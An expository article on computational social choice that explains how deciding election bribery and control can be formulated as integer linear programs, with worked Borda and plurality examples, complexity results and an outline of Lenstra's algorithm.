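# Using integer linear programming to decide whether an election can be manipulated by bribery or control

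## Elections, bribery, control and integer programs

Bribery and control are two ways of tampering with an election. Bribery changes some of the votes, while control changes who takes part, for instance by disqualifying a candidate or keeping some voters off the register. Computational social choice, a field between computer science and the theory of voting, studies how much computation it takes to find out whether such an attack can succeed and what the cheapest successful attack is. One of its standard tools is the integer linear program (ILP), a set of linear inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers. ILPs suit these problems because votes come in whole numbers and many voting rules pick a winner by comparing sums of votes.

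### Voting rules

An election consists of a set of candidates and a collection of votes, and a voting rule picks the winner or winners. Under most rules, a vote is a preference order, which ranks all candidates from best to worst without ties. With candidates a, b and c, "abc" ranks a first, b second and c third. For example, in an election with nine voters, four might vote abc, three bca and two cba.

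Plurality gives a candidate one point for each first place, so a wins with 4 points against 3 for b and 2 for c. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each candidate ranked below it on a ballot, which here means 2, 1 or 0 points per ballot. Under Borda, b wins with 12 points, ahead of a with 8 and c with 7. Plurality and Borda are both scoring rules, which assign a fixed number of points to each position on the ballot.

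A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head, meaning that more than half of the voters prefer the Condorcet winner to each rival. Here b is the Condorcet winner, beating a by 5 to 4 and c by 7 to 2. The plurality winner, a, loses to both b and c. Some elections have no Condorcet winner. For example, if three voters vote abc, bca and cab, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

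In approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as they like instead of ranking them, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. If the four abc voters approve only a and the other five approve both b and c, then b and c tie for first place with five approvals each.

### Bribery and control

*How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006; journal version 2009) posed the basic bribery problem. Given an election, a chosen candidate and a number k, can a briber make that candidate win by changing at most k ballots? A bribed voter casts whatever ballot the briber asks for. In richer versions, each voter has a price, or a weight that makes the ballot count several times.

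Control was studied before bribery. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, drafted in 1987 and published in 1992) considers a chair who runs the election, knows every ballot and wants a particular candidate to win. The voters always vote sincerely. The table shows each attack applied to the nine-voter plurality election, in which candidate a starts ahead with 4 votes, against 3 and 2 for the others.

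| Attack | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Some ballots | One abc voter switches to bac; b wins with 4 votes to 3 for a |
| Adding voters | Unregistered voters join | Two bca voters register; b beats a 5–4 |
| Deleting voters | Some voters drop out | Two abc voters lose their registration; b wins with 3 votes to 2 each |
| Partitioning voters | Two committees each pick a nominee, then everyone votes on the nominees | Four abc and two bca voters nominate a; the other three nominate c, who beats a 5–4 |
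| Adding candidates | Spoilers enter | With only a and b standing, b leads 5–4; c enters and a wins |
| Deleting candidates | Some candidates drop out | The chair disqualifies c, and b beats a 5–4 |
| Partitioning candidates | Some candidates face a preliminary round, whose winner joins the rest | a and b meet first; b wins 5–4, then beats c 7–2 |

Partitioning the voters makes c win without changing any ballots, even though c has the fewest first places. A partition also needs a rule for first-round ties, under which either all tied candidates advance or none do. In run-off partition, a variant of candidate partition, both groups of candidates hold a first round and the two winners face each other.

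All the examples in the table are constructive, since each makes a chosen candidate win. A destructive attack only has to stop a particular candidate from winning. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) introduced the destructive version of control. For example, a chair who only wants *a* to lose can delete *c*, regardless of who wins instead.

It also matters whether a tie counts as success. Suppose a briber wants c to win the plurality election. If one abc voter switches to c, the result is a three-way tie at 3 votes, which makes c a co-winner. The briber needs two such voters to make c the unique winner. For a unique winner, the inequalities require c to have at least one more point than each rival, instead of at least as many. Faliszewski and colleagues note that most of their proofs still work under this stricter condition with small changes.

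The literature is less consistent about what counts as a successful destructive attack. In the co-winner model, *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (2012) requires that the disliked candidate not be among the winners, whereas *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (2010) requires only that the candidate not be the sole winner. Adding one bca voter to the nine leaves a tied with b at 4 votes, which succeeds under the second definition but not the first. Such variants add up quickly, and *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) counts 44 standard control types.

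### Hardness as protection

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, who defined control, wanted to protect elections from manipulation. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite had proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible winners, every non-dictatorial rule that always elects a single candidate gives some voter, in some election, a reason to misreport their preferences. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) argued that such a rule might still be safe in practice if working out the right false ballot takes too long. Its example was a tie-break from chess tournaments, which adds up the scores of the opponents a player has defeated. Under this tie-break, a voter who ranks a favourite first can accidentally help the favourite's rivals.

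A problem is in P if some method solves every instance in polynomial time, that is, within a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Bribery is usually in NP, because one can check a proposed list of changed ballots by recounting the votes. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and it is NP-complete if it is also in NP. No NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method unless P = NP.

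Plurality bribery is in P. An algorithm can repeatedly pick a current winner and switch one of that winner's voters to the chosen candidate until the chosen candidate wins. This takes at most one bribe per voter. For approval voting, Faliszewski and colleagues proved the corresponding problem NP-complete.

Hardness proofs translate a known hard problem into the one being studied. For adding candidates under plurality, Bartholdi and colleagues start from Hitting Set, an NP-complete problem that asks whether K elements are enough to include at least one member of each of s given sets. They build an election with candidates p, r and d, plus one possible spoiler for each element. They choose the voters so that p starts with 2s first places, r with 3s − 1 and d with 2s − K − 1. For each set, one voter ranks the spoilers for that set's elements first and r next, so r loses that vote as soon as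 any of those spoilers enters the race. Each spoiler also takes one further vote from p and one from r, and none from d.

After j spoilers enter, p has 2s − j votes. p then beats r only if all s set voters have stopped voting for r, and beats d only if j is at most K. A chair who could always find the right spoilers could therefore solve every instance of Hitting Set.

A voting rule is *immune* to a type of control if that control can never work, *vulnerable* if it can work and the chair can determine in polynomial time whether it will, and *resistant* if determining this is NP-hard. Plurality is resistant to every kind of candidate control that Bartholdi and colleagues examined, but vulnerable to voter control. With a fixed slate, each extra voter adds one vote to one candidate, whatever the other voters do, whereas the votes an extra candidate takes depend on which other candidates enter.

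Condorcet voting, which elects the Condorcet winner or nobody, is vulnerable or immune to candidate control. It resists voter control when the chair wants to make a particular candidate win, but Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe found that a chair who only wants to stop a candidate from winning can work out all three kinds of voter control in polynomial time.

The 1987 draft also held that NP-complete problems apparently need exponential time, but that view is now outdated. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, with a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables n. This refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no such algorithm exists. OpenAI announced its own refutation the same month.

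OpenAI's algorithm is of no practical help to someone trying to bribe an election. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. P versus NP remains open. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that the two differ at 96 percent.

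### Few candidates, many voters

NP-hardness is defined in terms of total input size, but an election has at least two sizes, the number of candidates and the number of voters. Parameterized complexity separates them. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) for a parameter k if some method solves it in time f(k) times a fixed polynomial in the input size n, where f may grow arbitrarily fast. It is in XP if the time is $n^{f(k)}$, so the degree of the polynomial rises with k. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, $2^k n^3$ is about $10^{12}$ steps and $n^k$ is $10^{30}$.

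The choice of parameter matters for control by adding candidates under plurality. With m possible spoilers, the chair can try all $2^m$ combinations and recount the votes for each. Five spoilers require 32 recounts regardless of the number of voters, so the problem is FPT in the number of candidates. If the parameter is instead K, the number of spoilers the chair may add, trying every combination of at most K spoilers takes roughly $m^K$ recounts, which only shows that the problem is in XP.

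Nobody expects to do much better, because Hitting Set is W[1]-hard for the parameter K, and the translation above leaves K unchanged. Researchers believe that W[1]-hard problems are not FPT. The Exponential Time Hypothesis used to be a main argument for that belief, but it no longer is.

An FPT algorithm is not necessarily fast, either. Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* that a running time of $2^k n^3$ may be useless at k = 100.

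Bribery is harder to enumerate, since the briber chooses the new ballots as well as the voters. Three candidates allow 6 preference orders, five allow 120 and ten allow more than 3.6 million. Most voting rules depend only on how many voters cast each order, but there are about $8 \times 10^{27}$ ways to distribute a million voters among 6 orders. For a fixed number of candidates, the number of possible tallies is a polynomial in the number of voters, of degree 5 for three candidates and 119 for five. Trying every tally is therefore an XP method, but it is impractical for a three-candidate race in a large city. An ILP describes the acceptable tallies without listing them, and Hendrik Lenstra's theorem on programs with few variables then moves many such problems from XP to FPT.

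### Whole numbers and fractions

A small case of adding voters shows what an ILP looks like. Four people vote under Borda: two abc, one bac and one cba. Candidates a and b have 5 points each and c has 2. The chair wants c to win alone and can register voters of two kinds, up to five of each. Let x be the number of new cba voters and y the number of new cab voters. A cba ballot gains c two points on a and one on b, and a cab ballot does the reverse. Since c trails both rivals by 3 and must finish at least one point ahead, the program is:

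$$\text{minimise } x + y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2x + y \ge 4, \quad x + 2y \ge 4, \quad 0 \le x, y \le 5, \quad x, y \text{ whole.}$$

Removing the whole-number requirement gives the LP relaxation, an ordinary linear program that computers can solve in polynomial time. Its optimum is x = y = 4/3, a total of 8/3 voters. The number of added voters must be whole, and rounding the LP solution is unreliable. Rounding down to one voter of each kind leaves all three candidates tied at 6 points, so c is only a co-winner. Rounding up to two of each makes c win but adds one more voter than necessary, because two cba voters and one cab voter already give c 8 points against 7 for b and 6 for a.

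The relaxation still gives a useful lower bound. Adding the two inequalities gives 3(x + y) ≥ 8, so no solution, fractional or whole, uses fewer than 8/3 voters. A whole-number solution must therefore use at least 3, which proves that no attack uses fewer voters than the three-voter one. Solvers repeat this reasoning on a large scale by splitting the problem (for example, into x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2), relaxing each part, and discarding any part whose bound is no better than a solution already found.

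This is trivial with two variables, but the number of splits can grow rapidly as variables are added, and integer programming is itself NP-complete. Writing an attack as an ILP therefore removes none of its worst-case difficulty. It does let the attacker use general-purpose solvers, and the values they return for x and y specify the attack.

Knowing only that a successful bribery exists is not always useful. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton (2012) showed in *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* that, if factoring large integers is hard, there are voting rules for which one can quickly decide whether a successful bribery exists but cannot quickly find one.

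### Worst cases and real elections

The election built from a Hitting Set instance needs a separate candidate for every element, so the problem becomes hard only as the number of candidates grows without limit. A presidential election has a handful of candidates and millions of voters. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick acknowledged in their 1989 paper that real elections may be too small or too regular for computational hardness to deter anyone, that effective shortcuts may exist, and that only experiments can settle the question.

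Later experiments have favoured the attacker. Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann (2018), in *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming*, wrote ILPs for NP-hard problems of deleting voters or candidates and ran them on a personal computer using CPLEX, a commercial solver. It solved every instance in their test set to optimality. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, which concern the worst instance of each size, because a benchmark contains only the elections somebody collected. But it weakens the argument that NP-hardness protects elections from control. So does the work of Bui and colleagues, who found polynomial-time approximations for some NP-hard control problems, though they also proved that many others have none.

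Many people run these computations with no intention of attacking an election. Faliszewski and colleagues remark that "bribes are simply payments", and a campaign that knows roughly what it costs to win over each kind of voter has the same minimisation problem to solve as a briber. A get-out-the-vote drive is control by adding voters. Officials checking a count want to know how few misread ballots could have changed the result, which is destructive bribery with errors in place of bribes. This number is the margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots that must change for the winner to change. A losing candidate can also use it to see how close the race was. In the nine-voter plurality election, the margin is one ballot.

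## Writing a bribery or control question as an integer program

Most voting rules depend only on how many voters cast each ballot, so a bribery plan can be written as a list of whole numbers, such as how many abc voters switch to cab and how many bca voters switch to cba. Faliszewski and colleagues used these numbers as the variables of an integer program that covers bribery under every scoring rule. Voters who cast the same ballot form one voter type, and an ILP whose variables count voters of each type is called a type-count program.

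### The bribery program

With m candidates there are m! preference orders, or 6 when m = 3. Let $n_i$ be the number of voters who hold order i, for i from 1 to m!. The variable $s_{i,j}$ is the number of voters who move from order i to order j, so $s_{i,i}$ is the number who keep order i. The briber can change at most k ballots and wants candidate p to finish first, alone or in a tie.

Four groups of constraints express this. Numbers of voters cannot be negative:

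$$s_{i,j} \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j.$$

Each voter of type i ends up with one order, old or new, so the variables for that type add up to the number of voters in it:

$$\sum_{j} s_{i,j} = n_i \quad \text{for each } i.$$

The briber changes at most k ballots, and voters who keep their order do not count towards the limit:

$$\sum_{i \ne j} s_{i,j} \le k.$$

After the bribery, $t_j = \sum_i s_{i,j}$ voters hold order j. Write $\alpha_j(x)$ for the points that order j gives candidate x. No rival may outscore p:

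$$\sum_j \alpha_j(p)\, t_j \;\ge\; \sum_j \alpha_j(r)\, t_j \quad \text{for each rival } r.$$

The voting rule fixes the points in advance, so both sides are sums of variables multiplied by constants, as a linear program requires.

This program has a solution whenever a successful bribery exists. The solution sets each variable to the number of voters the bribery moves from one order to another. These counts are non-negative whole numbers that add up correctly for each type, at most k voters move, and every rival inequality holds because p wins.

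Conversely, any whole-number solution gives a successful bribery. For each type i, order 1 goes to any $s_{i,1}$ of its voters, order 2 to any $s_{i,2}$ of the remaining voters, and so on. Since the variables for type i add up to $n_i$, every voter of that type receives exactly one order. At most k voters receive a new ballot, order j ends up with $t_j$ voters, and the rival inequalities make p a winner.

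The phrase "in any order" applies only if all abc voters are interchangeable, which is false if some of them charge more than others. Handling individual prices requires a modified program.

A solution may contain pointless moves, such as one voter switching from abc to cab while another switches from cab to abc. These don't affect the yes-or-no answer, because removing them leaves a valid solution that changes fewer ballots. To find the fewest ballots that must change, a briber can drop the limit k and have the solver minimise the number of changed ballots.

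### A Borda election with ten voters

Ten people vote under Borda. Five vote abc, three vote bca and two vote cab. Candidate a has 12 points, b has 11 and c has 7. The briber wants c to win.

The program has 36 variables. Nobody starts with acb, bac or cba, so the 18 variables that move voters out of those orders must equal zero. The rival inequalities, after cancelling terms that appear on both sides, are:

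$$t_{bca} + t_{cab} + 2t_{cba} \ge 2t_{abc} + t_{acb} + t_{bac} \quad (c \text{ against } a),$$

$$t_{acb} + 2t_{cab} + t_{cba} \ge t_{abc} + 2t_{bac} + t_{bca} \quad (c \text{ against } b).$$

With the original ballots, these read 5 ≥ 10 and 4 ≥ 8, so c trails a by 5 points and b by 4.

One bribe is not enough for c to win. It can give c at most two more points, for a score of 9. Each ballot contributes three points, so the three scores always add up to 30. That leaves at least 21 points for a and b together, so one of them must have at least 11.

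Two bribes are enough. In the solution below, each row shows where the voters of one type end up.

| From | abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| bca | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| cab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| New tally | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

One abc voter switches to cab and another to cba. The new scores are 9 for a, 10 for b and 11 for c. Switching two abc voters to cab also makes c win, with 10 for a, 9 for b and 11 for c, so a solver could return either plan.

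The LP relaxation gives a minimum of 1.5 bribes. To match both rivals, c needs at least a third of the 30 points, 3 more than it has, and each bribe adds at most 2. Moving one abc voter to cab and half of another to cba achieves this minimum, with all three candidates on 10 points. Since the number of bribes must be whole, this bound confirms that two is the minimum.

### Deleting and adding voters

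Voter control needs fewer variables, because the chair chooses whom to remove or admit but has no say over their ballots. For deletion, let $d_i$ be the number of voters of type i who lose their vote. Each $d_i$ lies between 0 and $n_i$, their sum is at most k, and the new tally of order i is $n_i - d_i$. In the ten-voter election, the chair's problem is:

$$\text{minimise } d_{abc} + d_{bca} + d_{cab}$$

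$$\text{subject to} \quad 2d_{abc} - d_{bca} - d_{cab} \ge 5, \quad d_{abc} + d_{bca} - 2d_{cab} \ge 4,$$

with upper limits of 5, 3 and 2 on the three variables. The inequality on the left says that c catches a, and the one on the right that c catches b. Deleting a cab voter only hurts c in both, and the right-hand inequality cannot hold with fewer than four deletions. Four are enough. Removing four abc voters leaves b and c tied on 7 points and a on 4, while removing three abc voters and one bca voter leaves everyone on 6. Here the LP relaxation also gives 4, so allowing fractions makes no difference.

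Adding voters works the same way with the sign reversed. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2016) wrote out this version for any scoring rule in *High-Multiplicity Election Problems*. The variable $x_i$ counts the new voters of type i and cannot exceed the number of unregistered voters of that type. The new number of type i voters is $n_i + x_i$. If cab and cba voters are available, adding two cba voters and one cab voter ties all three candidates at 13 points.

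Bribing, deleting and adding voters require different numbers of actions because one bribe has the same effect as one deletion plus one addition. It removes a ballot from the rivals and adds one for the favourite.

The method also handles partitioning the voters. Let $x_i$ be the number of type-i voters in one committee, which leaves $n_i - x_i$ for the other. The chair picks a nominee for each committee and writes inequalities that make those candidates win. The final needs no variables, because everyone votes in it and the original ballots determine its result. The chair therefore solves one program for each pair of nominees that would let p win or tie the final. In the ten-voter election, a committee of the five abc voters nominates a. The other five voters give c 7 points, b 6 and a 2, so they nominate c, which ties a 5–5 in the final.

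### Sole winners and destructive attacks

To make p the sole winner, the attacker adds 1 to the rival's side of each inequality. In the deletion program, the right-hand sides rise from 5 and 4 to 6 and 5, and the chair has to remove five voters instead of four. The two-bribe plan already made c the sole winner, so the briber needs no extra bribes to meet the stricter condition.

A destructive attack takes one program per rival of the disliked candidate. If the rule always elects somebody, the disliked candidate fails to win alone exactly when another candidate wins or ties. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* uses this fact to reduce the destructive problem to the constructive one. The attacker checks whether each rival can become a co-winner, then takes the cheapest plan. Under a scoring rule, the programs can be smaller. One rival only has to match the disliked candidate's score, even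 if a third candidate wins, so each program needs a single score inequality. To keep the disliked candidate from being among the winners, the rival must finish at least one point ahead.

Condorcet voting sometimes elects nobody, so a disliked candidate can be stopped without making another candidate win. At least one rival must beat or tie the disliked candidate head-to-head, and for each rival this condition is again a single inequality.

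For the ten-voter election, these programs give the following minimum numbers of voters, assuming that new voters of every type are available.

| Attack | c ties for first | c wins alone | a does not win alone | a does not win at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing voters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Adding voters | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Deleting voters | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Stopping a is much easier than electing c, because b is only one point behind a. Deleting one abc voter leaves a and b tied at 10 points, which counts as a success under only one of the two definitions of a destructive attack.

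### Which rules fit a single program

Only the rival inequalities in the bribery program depend on the voting rule. For another rule, the attacker can replace them, provided that linear inequalities can express who wins. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* calls a rule *integer-linear-program implementable* if, for every set of candidates and every candidate p in it, a single set of linear inequalities in $n_1, \ldots, n_{m!}$ holds exactly when p wins. A computer must also be able to write down the inequalities in time polynomial in m!. The definition has two versions, one that requires p to win alone and one that allows ties.

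All the usual scoring rules qualify, including plurality, Borda and k-approval, which gives one point to each of the top k candidates on a ballot. Condorcet voting also qualifies, with an inequality for each rival r that requires the orders ranking p above r to have more voters in total than the orders ranking r above p.

Some rules cannot qualify. If two tallies both satisfy a linear inequality, so does the tally halfway between them. A rule therefore has no single set of inequalities if p can win two elections but lose the one halfway between. Instant-runoff voting is an example. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and counts each ballot for its highest remaining candidate. Consider three elections with 34 voters each:

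| Election | acb | cab | bca | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many a supporters | 16 | 10 | 8 | b drops out, and c beats a 18–16 |
| Many b supporters | 8 | 10 | 16 | a drops out, and c beats b 18–16 |
| Halfway between | 12 | 10 | 12 | c drops out first |

Instant-runoff voting needs a separate set of inequalities for each order in which candidates can drop out.

A looser definition, which Dorn and Schlotter arrived at independently in *Multivariate Analysis of Swap Bribery* (2010), allows this. Under this definition, a rule is *described by linear inequalities* if p wins whenever the tally satisfies at least one of several sets of inequalities, where the number of sets depends only on the number of candidates. The attacker solves one program per set, and the attack can succeed if any of the programs has a solution.

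The list of single-program rules in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* also includes Dodgson's rule, which elects whichever candidate needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on ballots to become the Condorcet winner. That entry looks doubtful, because it cites the earlier bribery paper in which the same three researchers wrote that a direct integer program for making someone a Dodgson winner seems to fail. They could write a program only for the narrower question of whether bribery can bring a candidate's number of swaps down to a given target.

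### Several attacks at once

A real attacker might discourage some voters, register others and persuade a rival to withdraw, all in the same campaign. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* models this by letting the attacker combine adding candidates, deleting candidates, adding voters, deleting voters and bribing voters, with a separate limit on each.

Removing a candidate changes the list of possible orders, so the choice of candidates does not fit into the same program as the choice of voters. Instead, the algorithm tries every set of candidates K that contains p. There are $2^{m-1}$ such sets, where m is the total number of candidates, including potential spoilers. For each set that the limits on candidates allow, the algorithm removes all other candidates from every ballot and writes one program for the choice of voters.

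That program has a variable $x_i$ for the voters of type i whom the attacker adds, $d_i$ for those whom the attacker deletes, and $s_{i,j}$ for moves between orders. The equation that ties them together is:

$$\sum_j s_{i,j} = n_i + x_i - d_i \quad \text{for each } i.$$

The right-hand side is the number of type-i voters after the attacker has added and deleted voters. The bribery part of the program starts from that number, so the attacker can add a voter and then bribe them. The other constraints limit each kind of attack and apply the voting rule's inequalities to the final tallies. With three candidates, the program has 36 + 6 + 6 = 48 variables.

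In the ten-voter election, c can reach first place with one bribe and one deletion together, but not with either alone. Deleting one abc voter leaves a and b on 10 points and c on 7. Bribing another abc voter to vote cab then leaves all three candidates tied on 9.

Removing a candidate is even more effective. Without b, the five abc ballots become ac, and the three bca and two cab ballots become ca. With two candidates, Borda gives one point for a first place, so a and c tie 5–5. One bribe then makes c the sole winner, 6–4.

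An attacker may have a single overall limit instead of five. For a given candidate set, the program then enforces this limit with only one inequality, which requires the total number of voters added, deleted and bribed to be at most the limit minus the number of candidates added or removed.

Mixing attacks can make the problem harder. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* describes a natural voting system where choosing candidates to add takes polynomial time, and so does choosing voters to add, but planning both together is NP-hard. This difficulty goes away when there are few candidates, because the algorithm can try every candidate set and, for each one, solve a single integer program that handles all the changes to the voters.

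### How many variables

None of these programs has a variable for an individual voter. Their size depends on the number of candidates, and it grows quickly.

| Candidates | Adding or deleting voters, m! | Bribery, (m!)² | Bribery with two lists, 2 · m! | Adding or deleting approval voters, 2^m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 36 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 576 | 48 | 16 |
| 5 | 120 | 14,400 | 240 | 32 |
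| 6 | 720 | 518,400 | 1,440 | 64 |

The column for two lists is based on another way of describing a bribery, which Faliszewski and colleagues use elsewhere in their paper. One list gives the number $b_i$ of voters the briber recruits from each type i, and the other gives the number $g_i$ of recruits who receive each order i as their new ballot. It does not matter which recruit receives which ballot, so the two lists only need to have the same total. The new tally for order i is $n_i - b_i + g_i$, and the total of the $b_i$ is at most k.

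Under scoring rules, moving p to the top of a bribed ballot never lowers p's score or raises a rival's, so the briber only needs to consider new ballots that rank p first. With three candidates, that leaves 6 variables for the bribed voters' original ballots and 2 for their new ones.

The larger program is still necessary when the price depends on how much a voter's ballot changes. In *swap bribery*, the briber pays for each exchange of two neighbouring candidates on a ballot. Dorn and Schlotter replace the limit on the number of bribes with a budget:

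$$\sum_{i \ne j} c_{i,j}\, s_{i,j} \le \beta,$$

where $c_{i,j}$ is the price of turning order i into order j and β is the money available. They also leave out the variables for voters who do not move, which brings the count for three candidates down from 36 to 30. Suppose that each swap costs 1. Turning abc into cab takes two swaps, and turning it into cba takes three. The plan in the table for the ten-voter election then costs 5, whereas moving two abc voters to cab costs 4, which is the minimum. The number of bribed voters is the same in both plans, but now the choice of new ballots matters.

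With m candidates there are $2^m$ possible approval ballots, which is fewer than the number of rankings when m ≥ 4. *Mixed Integer Programming with Convex/Concave Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) treats deleting voters under approval voting as a covering problem. Suppose that p has 2 approvals, b has 5 and c has 4. Deleting a voter who approves p never helps p, so the chair considers only the other voters. To leave neither b nor c with more approvals than p, the chair must remove at least three voters who approve b and at least two who approve c. A voter who approves both counts towards both targets. If there is only one such voter, the smallest deletion removes four voters: that one, two who approve only b and one who approves only c.

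When adding voters, the chair instead registers only people who approve p, and each one raises p's score relative to every candidate that person does not approve. A bribed voter may as well approve only p, so one variable per voter type is again enough.

The same work extends voter control to any rule whose winners can be described by linear inequalities, using one variable for each of the m! preference orders. For deletion, each tally in the rule's inequalities becomes the original number of voters with that order minus the number removed.

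The growth in the table affects running time. Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2018), in *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time*, point out that algorithms which group voters by type and then apply Lenstra's theorem typically run in time doubly exponential in the number of candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues showed that, if P and NP differ, no algorithm can solve bribery for every scoring rule in time polynomial in both the number of voters and the number of candidates, so some steep dependence on the number of candidates is unavoidable.

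### Counting ballots instead of listing them

The number of voters appears in the program only through constants such as $n_i$ and k, so it is natural to describe the election as a list of the different ballots with the number of voters who cast each. For example, four ballots might be written as "3 × abc, 1 × bca". Faliszewski and colleagues call this *succinct* input, and Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra call it *high-multiplicity* input. PrefLib, an online collection of election data, stores votes this way.

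The saving is large because a computer writes each count in binary, and the length of a binary number grows only with the logarithm of its value. If every voter in the ten-voter election stood for a million people, a full list would have ten million ballots, but the three counts of 5 million, 3 million and 2 million would take 66 binary digits in total. The program would keep its 36 variables and the same number of constraints, and only the constants would become longer.

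The number of bribes needed does not grow in proportion to the electorate. The election with ten voters needs two bribes, but 1.5 million are enough for ten million voters. One million abc voters switch to cab and half a million to cba, and all three candidates finish on 10 million points. This is the LP solution from the small election, which included half a voter, multiplied by a million. In a large electorate the fractions become whole numbers of people, so rounding matters much less.

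Succinct input is a problem for methods that try every possibility. For n voters, Faliszewski and colleagues bound the number of ways to fill in the two lists of recruits and new ballots by $n^{2 \cdot m!}$, a polynomial in n for a fixed number of candidates. For three candidates, the bound is $10^{12}$ with ten voters and $10^{84}$ with ten million. The succinct input for ten million voters is only a few dozen digits long, and the bound is not polynomial in that length.

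Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra looked for voting problems that are in P with a full list of ballots but hard with counts. They found no natural example, only one that uses a voting rule they invented, under which a candidate wins by receiving exactly half of all approvals. To make p win by adding candidates, the chair has to find new candidates whose approvals add up to a particular total. With a full list of ballots, a computer can work through every possible total. With counts, the number of totals can be exponential in the length of the input, and the problem becomes NP-complete.

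A count is also different from a weight. The chair can remove one of three abc voters, but must either keep or remove a single abc voter whose ballot counts three times. Under Borda with three candidates, adding or deleting voters is in P when the input gives counts and NP-complete when it gives weights. For counts, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra use the program with m! variables. Its constants may be very large, but the number of variables is fixed when the number of candidates is fixed, so Lenstra's theorem guarantees a polynomial-time solution.

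## Solving an integer program with few variables

For a fixed slate of candidates, the number of variables in a type-count program does not depend on the number of voters. Lenstra (1983), in *Integer Programming with a Fixed Number of Variables*, proved that for any fixed number of variables, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an integer solution to a system of linear inequalities or determine that none exists. Earlier researchers had done this only for one and two variables.

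Large counts take few digits to write down, so an algorithm that tries a variable's possible values one by one can take time exponential in the length of the input.

### A thin region in the plane

Suppose four people vote under Borda: one abc, one acb and two cab. Candidate a has 6 points, c has 5 and b has 1. The chair wants c to finish first, at least in a tie, and can admit delegates whose ballots count five times each. Up to 1,000 of them would vote bca and up to 1,000 would vote acb. Each bca delegate gains c five points on a and loses it five to b, and each acb delegate does the reverse. With x delegates of the first kind and y of the second, the chair needs:

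$$1 \le 5x - 5y \le 4, \quad 0 \le x, y \le 1000, \quad x, y \text{ whole.}$$

Half a bca delegate would satisfy the constraints, so the LP relaxation has a solution. There is no whole-number solution, because 5x − 5y is always a multiple of 5. For example, a single bca delegate puts c four points ahead of a but one point behind b.

The solutions of the relaxation form a diagonal strip that extends about 1,000 units in both x and y, but x − y stays between 0.2 and 0.8. The obvious search sets x to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and looks for a whole value of y each time. Each value of x gives a vertical line, and all 1,000 lines cross the strip without containing an integer solution. The lecture notes *IntOpt and Lattices* use a region of this kind to show why slicing along the original variables can fail. Slicing by the value of x − y immediately shows that there is no integer solution, because x −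 y would have to be a whole number and no whole number lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Lenstra's algorithm

Lenstra's algorithm finds a direction like x − y for any system of inequalities. It starts by making the region of fractional solutions roughly round. It picks d + 1 corners of the region, which form a triangle in the plane or a tetrahedron in three dimensions. It then swaps one corner for another as long as a swap increases the shape's volume by more than half, using ordinary linear programs to find the swaps. When no such swap remains, it stretches and squeezes the space until all sides of the shape have equal length. The region now contains a ball and fits inside a larger ball with the same centre, whose radius is at most $2d^{3/2}$ times as large.

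In the example, the coordinates u = (x − y − 0.5)/0.3 and v = (x + y − 1000)/1000 serve the same purpose by turning the strip into a near-square, with u and v both running from −1 to 1. This shape contains a circle of radius almost 1 and fits inside one of radius 1.42.

The transformation also moves the whole-number points. They still form a lattice, a regular grid generated by repeating a few basic steps, but the grid is now distorted. Adding a bca delegate is a step of (3.33, 0.001), and adding an acb delegate is a step of (−3.33, 0.001). These steps point in almost opposite directions, which makes the grid's shape hard to see. The LLL algorithm, named after Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász, runs in polynomial time and replaces such steps with ones that are closer to perpendicular. Here it can keep the first step and replace the second with the sum of the two, (0, 0.002).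 With these steps, it is easy to see that the points lie on vertical lines 3.33 apart, with a point every 0.002 along each line.

Next, the algorithm rounds the centre of the balls to a nearby grid point, which it can always find within $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{d}$ times the length of the longest step. If this point lies in the region, it is a solution and the search ends. If it lies outside, the longest step must be long compared with the smaller ball. Because the steps are nearly perpendicular, the grid then splits into parallel slices that are far apart, and few of them can reach the larger ball. Lenstra's estimates put the number of slices at no more than

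$$2d^2 \cdot 2^{d(d-1)/4} + 1,$$

which is 12 lines in the plane. This limit depends only on d, however large the numbers in the inequalities are.

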